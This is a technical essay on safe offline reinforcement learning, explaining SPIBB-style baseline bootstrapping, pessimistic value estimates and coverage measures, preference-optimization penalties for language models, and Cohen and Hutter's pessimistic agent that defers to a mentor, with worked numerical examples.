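Theorem 2 in the paper by Laroche and colleagues gives the usual improvement guarantee, with the slack

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[ (2/N∧) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) ] − [ Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(baseline) ]

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest return possible in absolute value, and Ĵ is the expected return in the fitted model.

The square root bounds the error, summed over next states, in the estimated transition probabilities of any state-action pair that occurs N∧ times. Quadrupling N∧ halves this bound. The bound must hold for all SA pairs at once, and 2^S appears because the proof covers every possible set of next states. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon over which errors build up, which is 20 steps when γ is 0.95. The 4 covers errors in the estimated returns of both the new policy and the baseline.

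The last bracket is the estimated gain, which offsets the rest of the slack. It is never negative, because the search can return the baseline itself. If the gain is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. Because the gain depends on the computed policy, the user learns ζ only after computing that policy. Raising N∧ reduces the first term, but it also forces the policy to copy the baseline in more places, which can only reduce the gain.

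Rare state-action pairs don't appear in the bound because the proof groups decisions into longer steps. Each step starts with a well-observed action and continues through any rare ones until the policy next chooses a well-observed action. The new policy and the baseline choose rare actions with the same probabilities, so if the baseline produced the log, the log contains data on where these longer steps lead. An earlier theorem required every pair to reach the threshold, so its bound became useless if even one pair was missing from the log.

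Laroche and colleagues describe their bound as Bayesian, in keeping with the percentile criterion. But the proof uses a concentration inequality, so δ is again a probability over the random draw of the log.

### Eight million observations, or ten

The main test problem in the paper is a grid with 25 states and four actions, where returns lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95. Suppose a user will tolerate a loss of 0.1 with δ = 0.05. The earlier theorem then requires every pair to occur at least

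8V² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) = 320,000 × 25.6 ≈ 8.2 million times.

Theorem 2 has a constant four times as large, so without any estimated gain, it requires an N∧ of about 32.8 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect that their proof overstates the error by a factor of two, which would explain the whole difference, but they haven't proved this.

Their experiments use thresholds such as 10 and 20. The first term of the slack is about 181 at N∧ = 10 and about 128 at N∧ = 20, but no policy can do more than 0.4 worse than the baseline on this grid, because the baseline earns 0.4 and returns can't be negative. N∧ would have to reach about two million before the first term fell below 0.4. The square root in that term is 2.26 at N∧ = 10, and two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so ten observations of a pair don't rule out any distribution.

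A hospital would be even further from a useful guarantee. The diuretic problem has 60 states, two actions and γ = 0.99. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, Theorem 2 requires about 1.6 billion patient-days for each state-action pair to limit the loss to ten percentage points of survival, again with no estimated gain. The requirement is this high partly because γ = 0.99 implies a horizon of 100 days, far longer than most hospital stays.

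In practice, then, users tune N∧. The theorem explains why copying the baseline where data are thin should help, but it doesn't certify any policy from the experiments.

### How SPIBB performed

On the grid, an agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and slips in another direction otherwise. The best policy earns 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating new logs, training a policy with every method and computing its true return. They reported the overall mean and the mean of the worst 1% of runs, which is more informative about safety.

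Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very bad. This sometimes happened even with large logs, because the baseline takes some actions so seldom that a large log may contain them only once or twice. The relaxed variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs. SPIBB itself did slightly worse, and with a low threshold it fell a little below the baseline on logs of ten trajectories.

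High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, but it did best with δ = 0.9, which gives a very weak guarantee. A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions matched the relaxed variant's average with a penalty coefficient of 0.003. At 0.004 or more, it learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and at 0.002 or less, it behaved like ordinary offline learning.

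When the logs came from a policy that chose actions at random, the relaxed variant lost its advantage and SPIBB did slightly better. Laroche and colleagues explain that the relaxed variant benefits from a baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions. An action that a competent baseline rarely takes is probably bad, so dropping it on weak evidence is usually right, but in a random log an action's rarity is unrelated to its quality.

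They also generated random environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, ordinary offline learning was better and safer than SPIBB on small logs, since almost any change was an improvement. With a very good baseline, only SPIBB and its relaxed variant remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. This suggests that SPIBB is most useful where current practice is already good, for example in a well-run hospital.

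In the last experiment, the researchers combined SPIBB with a neural network to control a simulated helicopter with continuous position and speed. Exact states almost never recur in such a problem, so they replaced the counts with a score that adds up how close each logged example of the same action is to the current state. Over 300 runs, a standard network did worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with any threshold of 1 or more. It also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold was 8 or more. Theorem 2 doesn't apply here because it covers only finite problems with real counts.

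The researchers in all these experiments could compare thresholds because they could measure how well the resulting policies performed. A hospital with only a log can't make that measurement, and the results don't show that a threshold of 10 or 20 would suit its patients.

### A softer limit, and a proof that failed

With N∧ = 12, SPIBB freezes an action that occurred 11 times and lets the optimizer do anything with one that occurred 13 times. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires that in every state

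Σ e(s,a) × |π_new(a|s) − π_baseline(a|s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over actions and the error e(s,a) shrinks with the square root of the count. Large changes are affordable for well-observed actions, and small ones for rare actions. In the four-action example, the method would first move probability from action 1 to action 4, which SPIBB forbids.

The safety proof for the full algorithm assumed that uncertainty grows slowly along a trajectory. On average, the error for the next state-action pair had to be less than 1/γ times the error for the current one. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. If the log contains the action 100 times, it contains each of those states about 50 times, so the error there is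 about 1.41 times as large. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. They also tested the assumption on random environments and found no baseline and log that satisfied it for any γ above 0.6.

Nadjahi and colleagues also gave a guarantee for policies that, according to the fitted model, choose better actions than the baseline in every state. Scholl and colleagues found that this proof also had a gap, because it applied a bound for averages of independent observations to returns computed from a model. They repaired it by using the average of the returns observed after each state-action pair and requiring the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline on those averages. If the observed returns are independent, the loss is then at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible return.

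In their benchmarks of 10,000 runs, the repaired method did slightly worse than the one whose proof had failed. The best member of the SPIBB family, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, was another variant without a proof, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. The soft methods did best with δ = 1, which makes a guarantee with probability 1 − δ vacuous.

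Scholl and colleagues then chose settings that would make the guarantees meaningful, in a test where a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. There are 25 states and five actions, and the baseline earns 29.5 against a best possible 43.1. They allowed a loss of 8, for which SPIBB needs an N∧ of about 2.07 million at δ = 0.05. They print 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95. They left SPIBB out because it would have returned the baseline with any log of reasonable size.

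With a million recorded steps, the repaired method averaged 32.1 in its worst 1% of runs, or 35.4 with an error bound that takes the variance of returns into account. Its guaranteed minimum was 21.5. The guarantee held in every run, although it was set to hold in only 99% of them, so the bound may well be too loose. The proof also requires the returns to be independent, which they can't fully be, because each log was a single long trajectory in which the returns from nearby steps overlap.

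### When the baseline has to be estimated

SPIBB can copy the baseline only if its action probabilities are known. Where they aren't, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates them from the log, as the diuretic study did. With this estimate, the failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, and the slack grows by

[2R / (1 − γ)] × √[ (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ]

where R is the largest reward in a single step, N is the number of trajectories, and the user chooses δ′. For the diuretic problem, with 36,570 stays and δ′ = 0.025, the extra slack is about 14 on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1.

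The proof also applies the original theorem as if the estimated policy had produced the log, on the grounds that it fits the log better than the true policy does. This argument is plausible but is not a full derivation, since the estimate depends on the log. In the experiments, however, the method performed only slightly worse with an estimated baseline than with a known one, so the bound again appears far too pessimistic.

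### Getting more out of the same log

The 2^S in Theorem 2 makes the required count grow in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, removed it by changing the proof and leaving the algorithm alone. They treat a step with many possible outcomes as a chain of yes-or-no steps: did the patient move to state 1, and if not, to state 2, and so on. Each link in the chain has only two outcomes, and the required count becomes

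N∧ = 32V² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] × ln(8S²A² / δ)

which grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For the 25-state grid this gives about 18.3 million instead of 32.8 million. For 100 states and four actions, with δ = 0.1, it gives about 21 million instead of 100 million. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers are still infeasible.

They therefore tested the result indirectly by running SPIBB with practical thresholds, computing the slack, and using sharper bounds to find lower thresholds with the same slack. On the grid, their sharpest version needed about half as much data as SPIBB to start improving on the baseline. But at practical thresholds the slack is far larger than any possible loss, so the experiment mainly shows that lower thresholds work well on these problems.

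Knowledge about the environment can save much more data. On a slippery grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same everywhere. If the user knows which state-action pairs share their probabilities, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools their counts, which cut the data needed on the 25-state grid by more than a factor of 100. The method can also discard an action without any data if even its best possible outcome is worse than the worst outcome of playing safe.

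Pooling is risky because one bad estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three of the five test problems, the average of the worst runs fell below the behavior policy's performance, and by more than with standard SPIBB. According to the paper, these losses were within the permitted slack, but in one of the three problems, a simulated taxi, that slack was about 2,895. A higher threshold reduced these losses.

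### Several rewards, and states to avoid

Like the 2015 held-out test, SPIBB protects only a single return. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the soft version to several rewards. The user gives each reward a weight, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted total. It also requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline on each reward in every state, according to the fitted model. Even if the user chooses the weights badly, no reward can fall more than a fixed amount below the baseline's. Adding rewards requires very little extra data, since the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

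Satija and colleagues tested the method on a grid with hazards and on hospital records of sepsis treatment. Their guarantee may need the same correction that Scholl and colleagues later made to the Soft-SPIBB bound, because it has the same form and also relies on returns from the fitted model.

Even with several rewards, the standard is still the baseline, which may itself be dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes this criticism of SPIBB and adds a *shield*, a filter that removes overly risky actions. The user must list the unsafe states and the target states, and must know which transitions are possible. The method computes an interval for each transition's probability from the log. It then finds each action's worst-case chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the safest possible choices afterward. The shield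 forbids an action if this chance is at or above a threshold θ.

The researchers ran each of four test problems 1,000 times. Shielding generally improved results on small logs, especially in the worst runs. In the largest problem, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

A small log may contribute little to this benefit. On an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes, one of the four problems, the method's formula gives a margin of roughly 0.7 on either side of a probability estimated from ten visits. Much of the benefit probably comes from the unsafe states and the map of possible moves, which the user supplied.

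The shield also changes the baseline by moving the probability of any forbidden action to the permitted ones. The improvement guarantee compares the new policy with this edited baseline, which may have a lower return than the original. θ also doesn't limit the total risk. The shield permits an action if the safest continuation would keep the risk below θ, but the policy doesn't have to follow that continuation, so the risks of successive permitted actions can add up to more than θ.

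## Pessimistic value estimates and the coverage they need

SPIBB needs a threshold to separate well-observed actions from rare ones. Another family of offline methods instead subtracts a penalty from every value estimate and optimizes the penalized estimates. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate, so a rarely tried action can still be chosen, but only if its estimated value is high enough to offset its large penalty.

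### A penalty for thin data

Suppose a hospital has used three protocols for the same kind of patient. The figures below are invented, and the hospital doesn't know those in the last column.

| Protocol | Patients | Survived | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| B | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

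The penalty for a protocol with n patients is √(ln(6/δ)/(2n)), where δ = 0.05. With probability at least 95%, all three estimates differ from the true rates by no more than their penalties.

An optimizer that relies on the estimates picks C, and survival falls to 70%. Four patients in a row would survive under C about 24% of the time, so this kind of error is not rare. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the problem *spurious correlation*, because the choice of action and the errors in the estimates come from the same data.

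A method that picks the highest lower bound chooses A. It misses B, which is better, but it can't go very wrong. Write b(a) for the penalty on protocol a, and â for the protocol it picks. Then, for any a,

true(â) ≥ lower(â) ≥ lower(a) = estimate(a) − b(a) ≥ true(a) − 2b(a)

The first step holds because the lower bounds lie below the truth, the second because â has the highest lower bound, and the last because the estimate for a is at most b(a) below the truth. The shortfall is therefore at most 0.31 against B and at most 0.10 against A. The large uncertainty about C doesn't affect these bounds. For an optimizer that maximizes the estimates themselves, the same argument gives a bound of b(a) + b(â), where b(â) may be as large as 0.77.

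### Several decisions in a row

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward:

1. Start at the last step, and set the value of everything after it to zero.
2. For each state and action, use the log to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ(s,a).
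4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and record that result as the state's value.
5. Move back one step and repeat from step 2.

The penalties are valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate in step 2 is within Γ of the true figure. The recorded values then can't exceed what the new policy really earns, because no step overestimates. They also can't be far below what a comparison policy π earns. In each state the algorithm's choice scores at least as well as π's action, and each step underestimates by at most 2Γ. If we add these errors along the path that π would take, we get

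J(π) − J(new) ≤ 2 × Σ E_π[ Γ(s_h, a_h) ]

where the sum runs over the H steps. The shortfall against π is at most twice the expected penalty along π's own path. Jin and colleagues proved this for the optimal policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, give it for any comparison policy.

The theorem makes few assumptions about the log. Rewards and next states must come from the real environment, but the people who produced the log could choose actions however they liked, even changing their practice as they learned from earlier patients. However, the bound is useless for a policy that often reaches states or takes actions for which the log has no data, because the penalty there is as large as the whole range of possible returns.

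### Measuring coverage

To turn the expected penalty into a number of episodes, we need to know how well the log covers π's path. *Single-policy concentrability* measures this. Let d_π(s,a) be the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and d_μ(s,a) the same for the behavior policy μ. Then

C* = max d_π(s,a) / d_μ(s,a)

where the maximum runs over all steps, states and actions, and 0/0 counts as 0. The star indicates that π is usually the optimal policy, but the definition works for any comparison policy.

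In a simple example, every patient arrives in the same condition and stays for two days. The doctors give a drug on day 1 half the time. Patients who get it have an 80% chance of being better on day 2, and those who don't have a 40% chance. On day 2, the doctors withhold the drug from 75% of the patients who are better and give it to half of those who aren't. The comparison policy always gives the drug on day 1, and on day 2 gives it only to patients who aren't better.

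| Day and condition | Action | Doctors | Comparison policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on arrival | give | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, better | withhold | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 2, not better | give | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

C* is 2. Other combinations of condition and action don't affect it, because the comparison policy never produces them. If the doctors gave the drug to only 2% of the patients who weren't better, the last ratio would be 0.2/0.008, and C* would be 25.

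C* grows much more slowly with the length of an episode than the importance weights of the held-out test. In Jiang and Xie's example, the behavior policy chooses at random between two actions in a single state. A policy that always takes the first action has a C* of 2 however long the episode is. Its importance weights can reach 2^H in an episode of H steps, which is over a million when H is 20. The weights compare whole sequences of decisions, whereas C* compares visits to states, and many sequences pass through the same state.

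### How fast the shortfall shrinks

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used C* to put different kinds of log on one scale. At C* = 1, the log comes from an expert who follows the optimal policy, and a learner can do well by imitation. Larger values mean that more of the log is irrelevant to that policy. Their pessimistic method doesn't need to know C* in advance.

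For problems with S states and logs of n episodes, the best achievable shortfall is of order

√( H³SC* / n )

ignoring constants and logarithms. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, were the first to reach this rate. Their simpler version of pessimistic value iteration had H⁵ in place of H³. One factor of H disappeared when they based the penalty on the measured variance of the outcomes rather than on their full range. The other came from how the proof uses data. It needs the estimated values and the estimated transitions to come from separate episodes, which naively means cutting the log into H pieces. Xie and colleagues first learned a rough value function, and then needed the small pieces only to estimate a correction to it.

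They also proved that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. Even being allowed to experiment may not help. For learners that can try any policy, the lower limit has the smaller of C* and A, the number of actions, in place of C*. If there are two actions and C* is 2, a hospital that ran trials on its patients could not get a better worst-case rate than one that only collected more records under current practice.

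Suppose every stay in the diuretic study lasted ten days, with 60 states and a C* of 2. For 36,570 stays, the formula gives a shortfall of about 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 6.4 if C* is 25. Unlike the SPIBB bounds, these figures leave out constants that could be large.

The rate also applies only once the log is big enough. According to *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022), the *Policy Finetuning* result is optimal only for shortfalls below 1/H^2.5, which in the ten-day example requires a log of around 12 billion stays. The paper's method, which learns values directly without estimating transition probabilities, reaches the optimal rate for shortfalls up to 1/H, which still requires about 12 million stays. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also criticizes the earlier result for its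 "enormous burn-in sample size".

C* can make a problem look harder than it is, because it depends only on the worst ratio. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, prove a bound that weights each state and action by how often π visits it and by how much the outcome varies there. The bound implies the H³ rate in the worst case and can be much smaller on easy problems. In the two-day example with a C* of 25, the average ratio on day 2 along the comparison policy's path is 6.4, because that policy reaches the badly covered case in only one stay in five.

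### The baseline as the comparison policy

So far π has been a policy that someone would like to match, such as the optimal one. If π is the behavior policy itself, every ratio is 1. The log always covers the policy that produced it, so pessimistic learning comes with a form of safe policy improvement at no extra cost:

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − 2 × (average penalty under the baseline)

The last term is the slack, which a hospital can estimate by averaging the penalties over its own log. In the three-protocol example it is about 0.12, so the new rule may lose up to 12 percentage points of survival. A log 100 times as large would reduce this possible loss to about 1.2 points, but no finite log would reduce it to zero.

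Some of this loss can happen. The doctors' mixture of the three protocols has a true survival rate of 90.3%, because they sometimes use B. The pessimistic method always chooses A, which has a rate of 90.0%, so it does slightly worse than the doctors but still meets its guarantee.

The slack is smaller when the doctors are consistent. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for nearly expert data the shortfall shrinks as 1/N in the number of samples N, rather than 1/√N. If doctors always did the same thing in the same state, a pessimistic learner would copy them and could go wrong only in states missing from the log. The guarantee is therefore tightest when the log gives the learner no way to learn how to improve on the doctors.

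### Absolute and relative pessimism

The methods above maximize a lower bound on the return, which is *absolute pessimism*. In terms of environments, they look for the policy that does best in the worst environment M consistent with the data:

maximize over π the minimum over M of J_M(π)

*Relative pessimism* maximizes the worst-case gain over a baseline:

maximize over π the minimum over M of [ J_M(π) − J_M(baseline) ]

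The baseline's gain is zero in every environment, so the best policy's worst-case gain can't be negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is among the plausible ones, and the new policy is then at least as good as the baseline, with no slack.

In the three-protocol example, relative pessimism leaves the doctors' mixture unchanged. The plausible ranges for A, B and C overlap, so any shift from one protocol to another might do harm. The method never does worse than the doctors, but it changes nothing until the log is large enough that the ranges for two protocols no longer overlap.

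Jiang and Xie use a problem with two actions, or arms, to show that the choice of criterion matters even when the data are the same. The numbers here are invented to fit their description. Arm 1 is worth exactly 0.5, and arm 2 is worth between 0.2 and 0.8. *Regret* is how much less the chosen arm is worth than the best arm.

| Policy | Worst return | Worst regret | Worst gain over arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
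| Always arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Always arm 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half and half | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.15 |

Maximizing the worst-case return means picking arm 1, while minimizing the worst-case regret means choosing between the arms by coin toss. If arm 2 is the baseline, relative pessimism keeps it, but absolute pessimism might give up a baseline worth 0.8 for a certain 0.5. This is less likely when the baseline produced the log, because its value is then fairly well known. It could easily happen if a hospital's baseline were a new guideline that few of its doctors had followed.

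Absolute pessimism also explains why a learner with too large a penalty stayed in the middle of the grid in the SPIBB experiments. The return from staying put was known with little uncertainty to be zero, which was higher than the penalized estimate for any route. A learner using relative pessimism would reject that policy, because the baseline reaches the goal.

Relative pessimism is much harder to compute. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* posed this NP-hard problem, starting from an inaccurate model with known limits on its error. The method improves on the baseline in states where the model is accurate and follows the baseline elsewhere. Even an approximate algorithm significantly outperformed standard methods in several test domains.

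This is difficult partly because both returns depend on the same unknown environment. With absolute pessimism, an algorithm can work backward and take the worst case separately at each state and action, provided the uncertainty about each is independent of the rest. But a bad transition lowers the returns of the new policy and the baseline by different amounts, depending on how often each policy reaches it, so the worst case for the difference at one state depends on the transitions at other states.

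### Value functions for large problems

When exact states almost never recur, as with the simulated helicopter, learners use *function approximation*. They choose from a class F of candidate value functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can represent. A policy's *value function* gives the expected return after each action in each state. It must satisfy the *Bellman equation*, under which the current value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

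A separate penalty at every state is hard to compute for a neural network, and the penalties can add up to far more caution than the data require. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism once, at the start of the episode. For each candidate policy, they keep all the functions in F that satisfy the Bellman equation nearly as well as possible on the log. They take the lowest value these functions give to the starting state, then choose the policy with the highest such value. The Bellman equation links a function's values across states, so they can't each be lowered independently, which makes the method less cautious overall.

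The shortfall against a comparison policy π is then at most of order

[V / (1 − γ)] × √( C_π ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

where V is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded transitions, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, and C_π measures coverage as before. The number of states has dropped out, so the bound can apply to very large problems. C_π can also be smaller than the largest ratio of visits, because it only has to capture differences between states that functions in F can detect.

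In exchange, the class F has to satisfy two assumptions:

- *Realizability*: F contains the true value function of every candidate policy, at least approximately.
- *Completeness*: if we take any function in F and compute the immediate reward plus the discounted value that the function gives to the next state, the result is also in F.

Realizability is a familiar assumption, and a bigger neural network makes it more plausible. Completeness is much stranger because adding functions to F can break it, since each new function needs its own updated version in F too. Without completeness, though, value estimation can fail. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which a standard method for estimating values diverges even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the right answer. Researchers later proved that realizability and good coverage are not enough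 for accurate estimates in general.

A baseline guarantee needs somewhat less, because in Jiang and Xie's version of the theorem completeness has to hold only for the comparison policy. A hospital would therefore need it only for the doctors' policy, but still couldn't easily check it. The usual methods can't even choose between two value functions, one of which is exactly right, unless someone supplies further candidate functions.

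### ATAC and ARMOR

Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC), by Cheng and colleagues (2022), applies relative pessimism to large problems using value functions, and adversarial model for offline reinforcement learning (ARMOR), by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), does so using models of the environment.

ARMOR applies the formula for relative pessimism directly. It keeps the models that fit the log nearly as well as the best one, then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference policy across those models. As Jiang and Xie explain, the learned policy is never worse than the reference as long as the true model is among those kept. Matching other well-covered policies also requires the log to cover the reference, which it does automatically when the reference is the behavior policy.

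ATAC relies on an identity that turns the gain over the behavior policy into an average over the log:

J(π) − J(baseline) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × average of [ Q(s, π) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are a logged state and action, Q is π's value function, and Q(s, π) is the average of Q over π's actions in s. One part of the program, the critic, looks for a value function that fits the data and makes this difference as small as possible, while the other part, the actor, changes the policy to make it larger. If the actor copies the baseline, the difference is zero whichever value function the critic chooses.

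The proofs don't fully cover the programs people run. Jiang and Xie point out that the implementation by Cheng and colleagues updates values in the usual way, from later steps to earlier ones. In problems with a fixed number of steps, this fixes the later values before pessimism about the starting state can influence them. The theory also assumes that an algorithm can adjust the policy separately in each state, but updating a neural network to improve its actions in one state may make them worse in another. Handling such networks efficiently is still an open problem.

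### From patients to preferences

The same problem arises when language models are trained on human preferences. The preference data contain answers from an original model, and training moves the new model toward answers that score well. If those answers are rare in the data, there is little evidence that their scores are accurate.

The usual remedy is a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio π_new/π_original over the new model's answers. Logarithms grow slowly. If training raises the probability of some answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, the ratio is 10,000, but its logarithm is only 9.2, so the answer adds 0.09 to the divergence. Jiang and Xie cite work by Huang and colleagues (2024), among others, showing that such penalties alone don't keep a model close to its data.

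The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so the same answer would add 100. This average also measures coverage (it was 6.4 on day 2 of the hospital example), so a chi-squared penalty directly discourages policies that the data cover badly. Huang and colleagues built this penalty into chi-squared preference optimization. They started from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate scoring model, and replaced the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the data cover a single comparison policy. If that policy is the original model, the ratio is 1 for every answer, as it was for the doctors.

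### How far offline improvement can go

Penalizing a policy for leaving the data requires choosing how strong to make the penalty. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, compared one large improvement with several small ones. They started from TD3+BC, a popular method that trains an actor to choose actions with high estimated value while penalizing its distance from the logged actions. In their version, a second actor stays close to the first instead of to the logged actions, a third stays close to the second, and so on, and they deploy only the last actor.

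They tested this on nine simulated robot tasks with four training runs per setting. A parameter T sets the total amount of improvement, and larger values mean weaker penalties. The table gives mean scores on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Total improvement T | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

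With weak penalties, the single step mostly fails, while four smaller steps still work well in the middle range. This would help someone who has only a log and can't test which value of T is best. But four steps scored below 20 in a quarter of the combinations of task and T above 1.5, compared with 54% for one step.

The benefit may not come from letting each actor start from the previous one. When Choi and colleagues tied all the later actors to the first one instead, average scores barely changed, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. Another difference from the single-step method is that the first of the four actors takes a smaller step and stays closer to the logged data. The critic learns from that actor, so it extrapolates less to unfamiliar actions. The final actor moves further from the logged data than the single-step policy does.

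None of this comes with a baseline guarantee. Choi and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement, but it subtracts twice the critic's error, and the proof does not ensure that this error is small. In a separate experiment with a different critic and randomized policies, extra steps helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On two tasks where the log came from an expert, the score stayed high after a single step but collapsed with longer chains.

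## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

A pessimistic learner with a fixed log can only avoid what its data doesn't cover. Cohen and Hutter apply the same worst-case rule to an agent that keeps learning while it acts and can defer any decision to a mentor.

Without the Markov assumption, the agent can't stay safe just by repeating actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. The same state may never come up again, and an action that was safe may become dangerous if the world changes. The agent therefore has to use its whole history to judge how much of what it knows applies to a new situation.

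### How the agent decides

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history h_t is everything that happened before step t. A world-model ν gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history and the action. The agent starts with a countable set M of world-models, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. Each has a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This gives the posterior weight w(ν|h_t). The true environment is μ.

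The agent also keeps a set of *mentor-models*, hypotheses about the mentor's policy, with their own weights. It updates these weights only on steps where the mentor acted. Values are discounted sums of reward multiplied by 1 − γ, so they too lie between 0 and 1.

The agent then repeats this calculation at every step:

1. Rank the world-models by posterior weight, and take them from the top until their total weight exceeds β.
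2. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of these top models. This is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
3. Find the policy with the highest pessimistic value, and call that value Y.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights. Compute the value X of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
5. Draw a positive random number Z. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise take the action that the policy from step 3 recommends.

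An invented example shows what β does. Four world-models remain, and the agent is comparing two plans.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of usual treatment | Value of new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all four models and picks the new treatment, which averages 0.73 against 0.58 for the usual treatment. With β = 0.95, the top set is A, B and C, since A and B together have a weight of only 0.90. The new treatment's pessimistic value is then 0.20 and the usual treatment's is 0.50, so the pessimistic agent prefers the usual treatment. With β = 0.85, the top set is A and B, and the pessimistic agent would prefer the new treatment.

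Suppose the agent, with β = 0.95, draws model A and a mentor-model whose value in that model is 0.70. The gap between X and Y is then 0.20. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing Z uniformly between 0 and 2, so the agent asks the mentor with probability 0.10. It judges its own plan by the worst case and the mentor's by a random draw, so it asks more often when its top models disagree about what its own plans would do. In a comment on the forum post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Rohin Shah noted that other designs typically need a separate program to detect unfamiliar situations, whereas this agent uses its own uncertainty to detect them.

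The mentor doesn't have to watch for danger either. Some schemes have a human monitor the agent and step in, but this fails if the human can't recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter only need the mentor not to take such a sequence of actions while in control.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove in Corollary 6 that, with probability 1, any shortfall in the agent's reward relative to the mentor's tends to zero. This guarantee applies to the policy the agent follows when it doesn't ask the mentor.

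By Corollary 7, the probability of asking tends to 0, also with probability 1. The agent might still ask infinitely often. For example, if it asked with probability 1/t at step t, the expected number of questions would grow without limit. Only the questions caused by Y = 0 are sure to stop eventually.

The proof of Corollary 6 assumes, for contradiction, that the mentor's policy is better by some fixed amount at infinitely many steps. At those steps, the agent would ask the mentor with at least some fixed positive probability. It would then see what happens one step after following the mentor often enough for all its top models to converge to the truth about that step. The mentor's advantage would have to come from later steps, because otherwise the agent's own policy would already have captured it.

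The same argument applies to the second step, the third and so on. An advantage that begins k steps in the future is worth at most γ^k today. This bound shrinks toward zero as k grows, so the advantage can't stay above a fixed amount, which contradicts the supposition.

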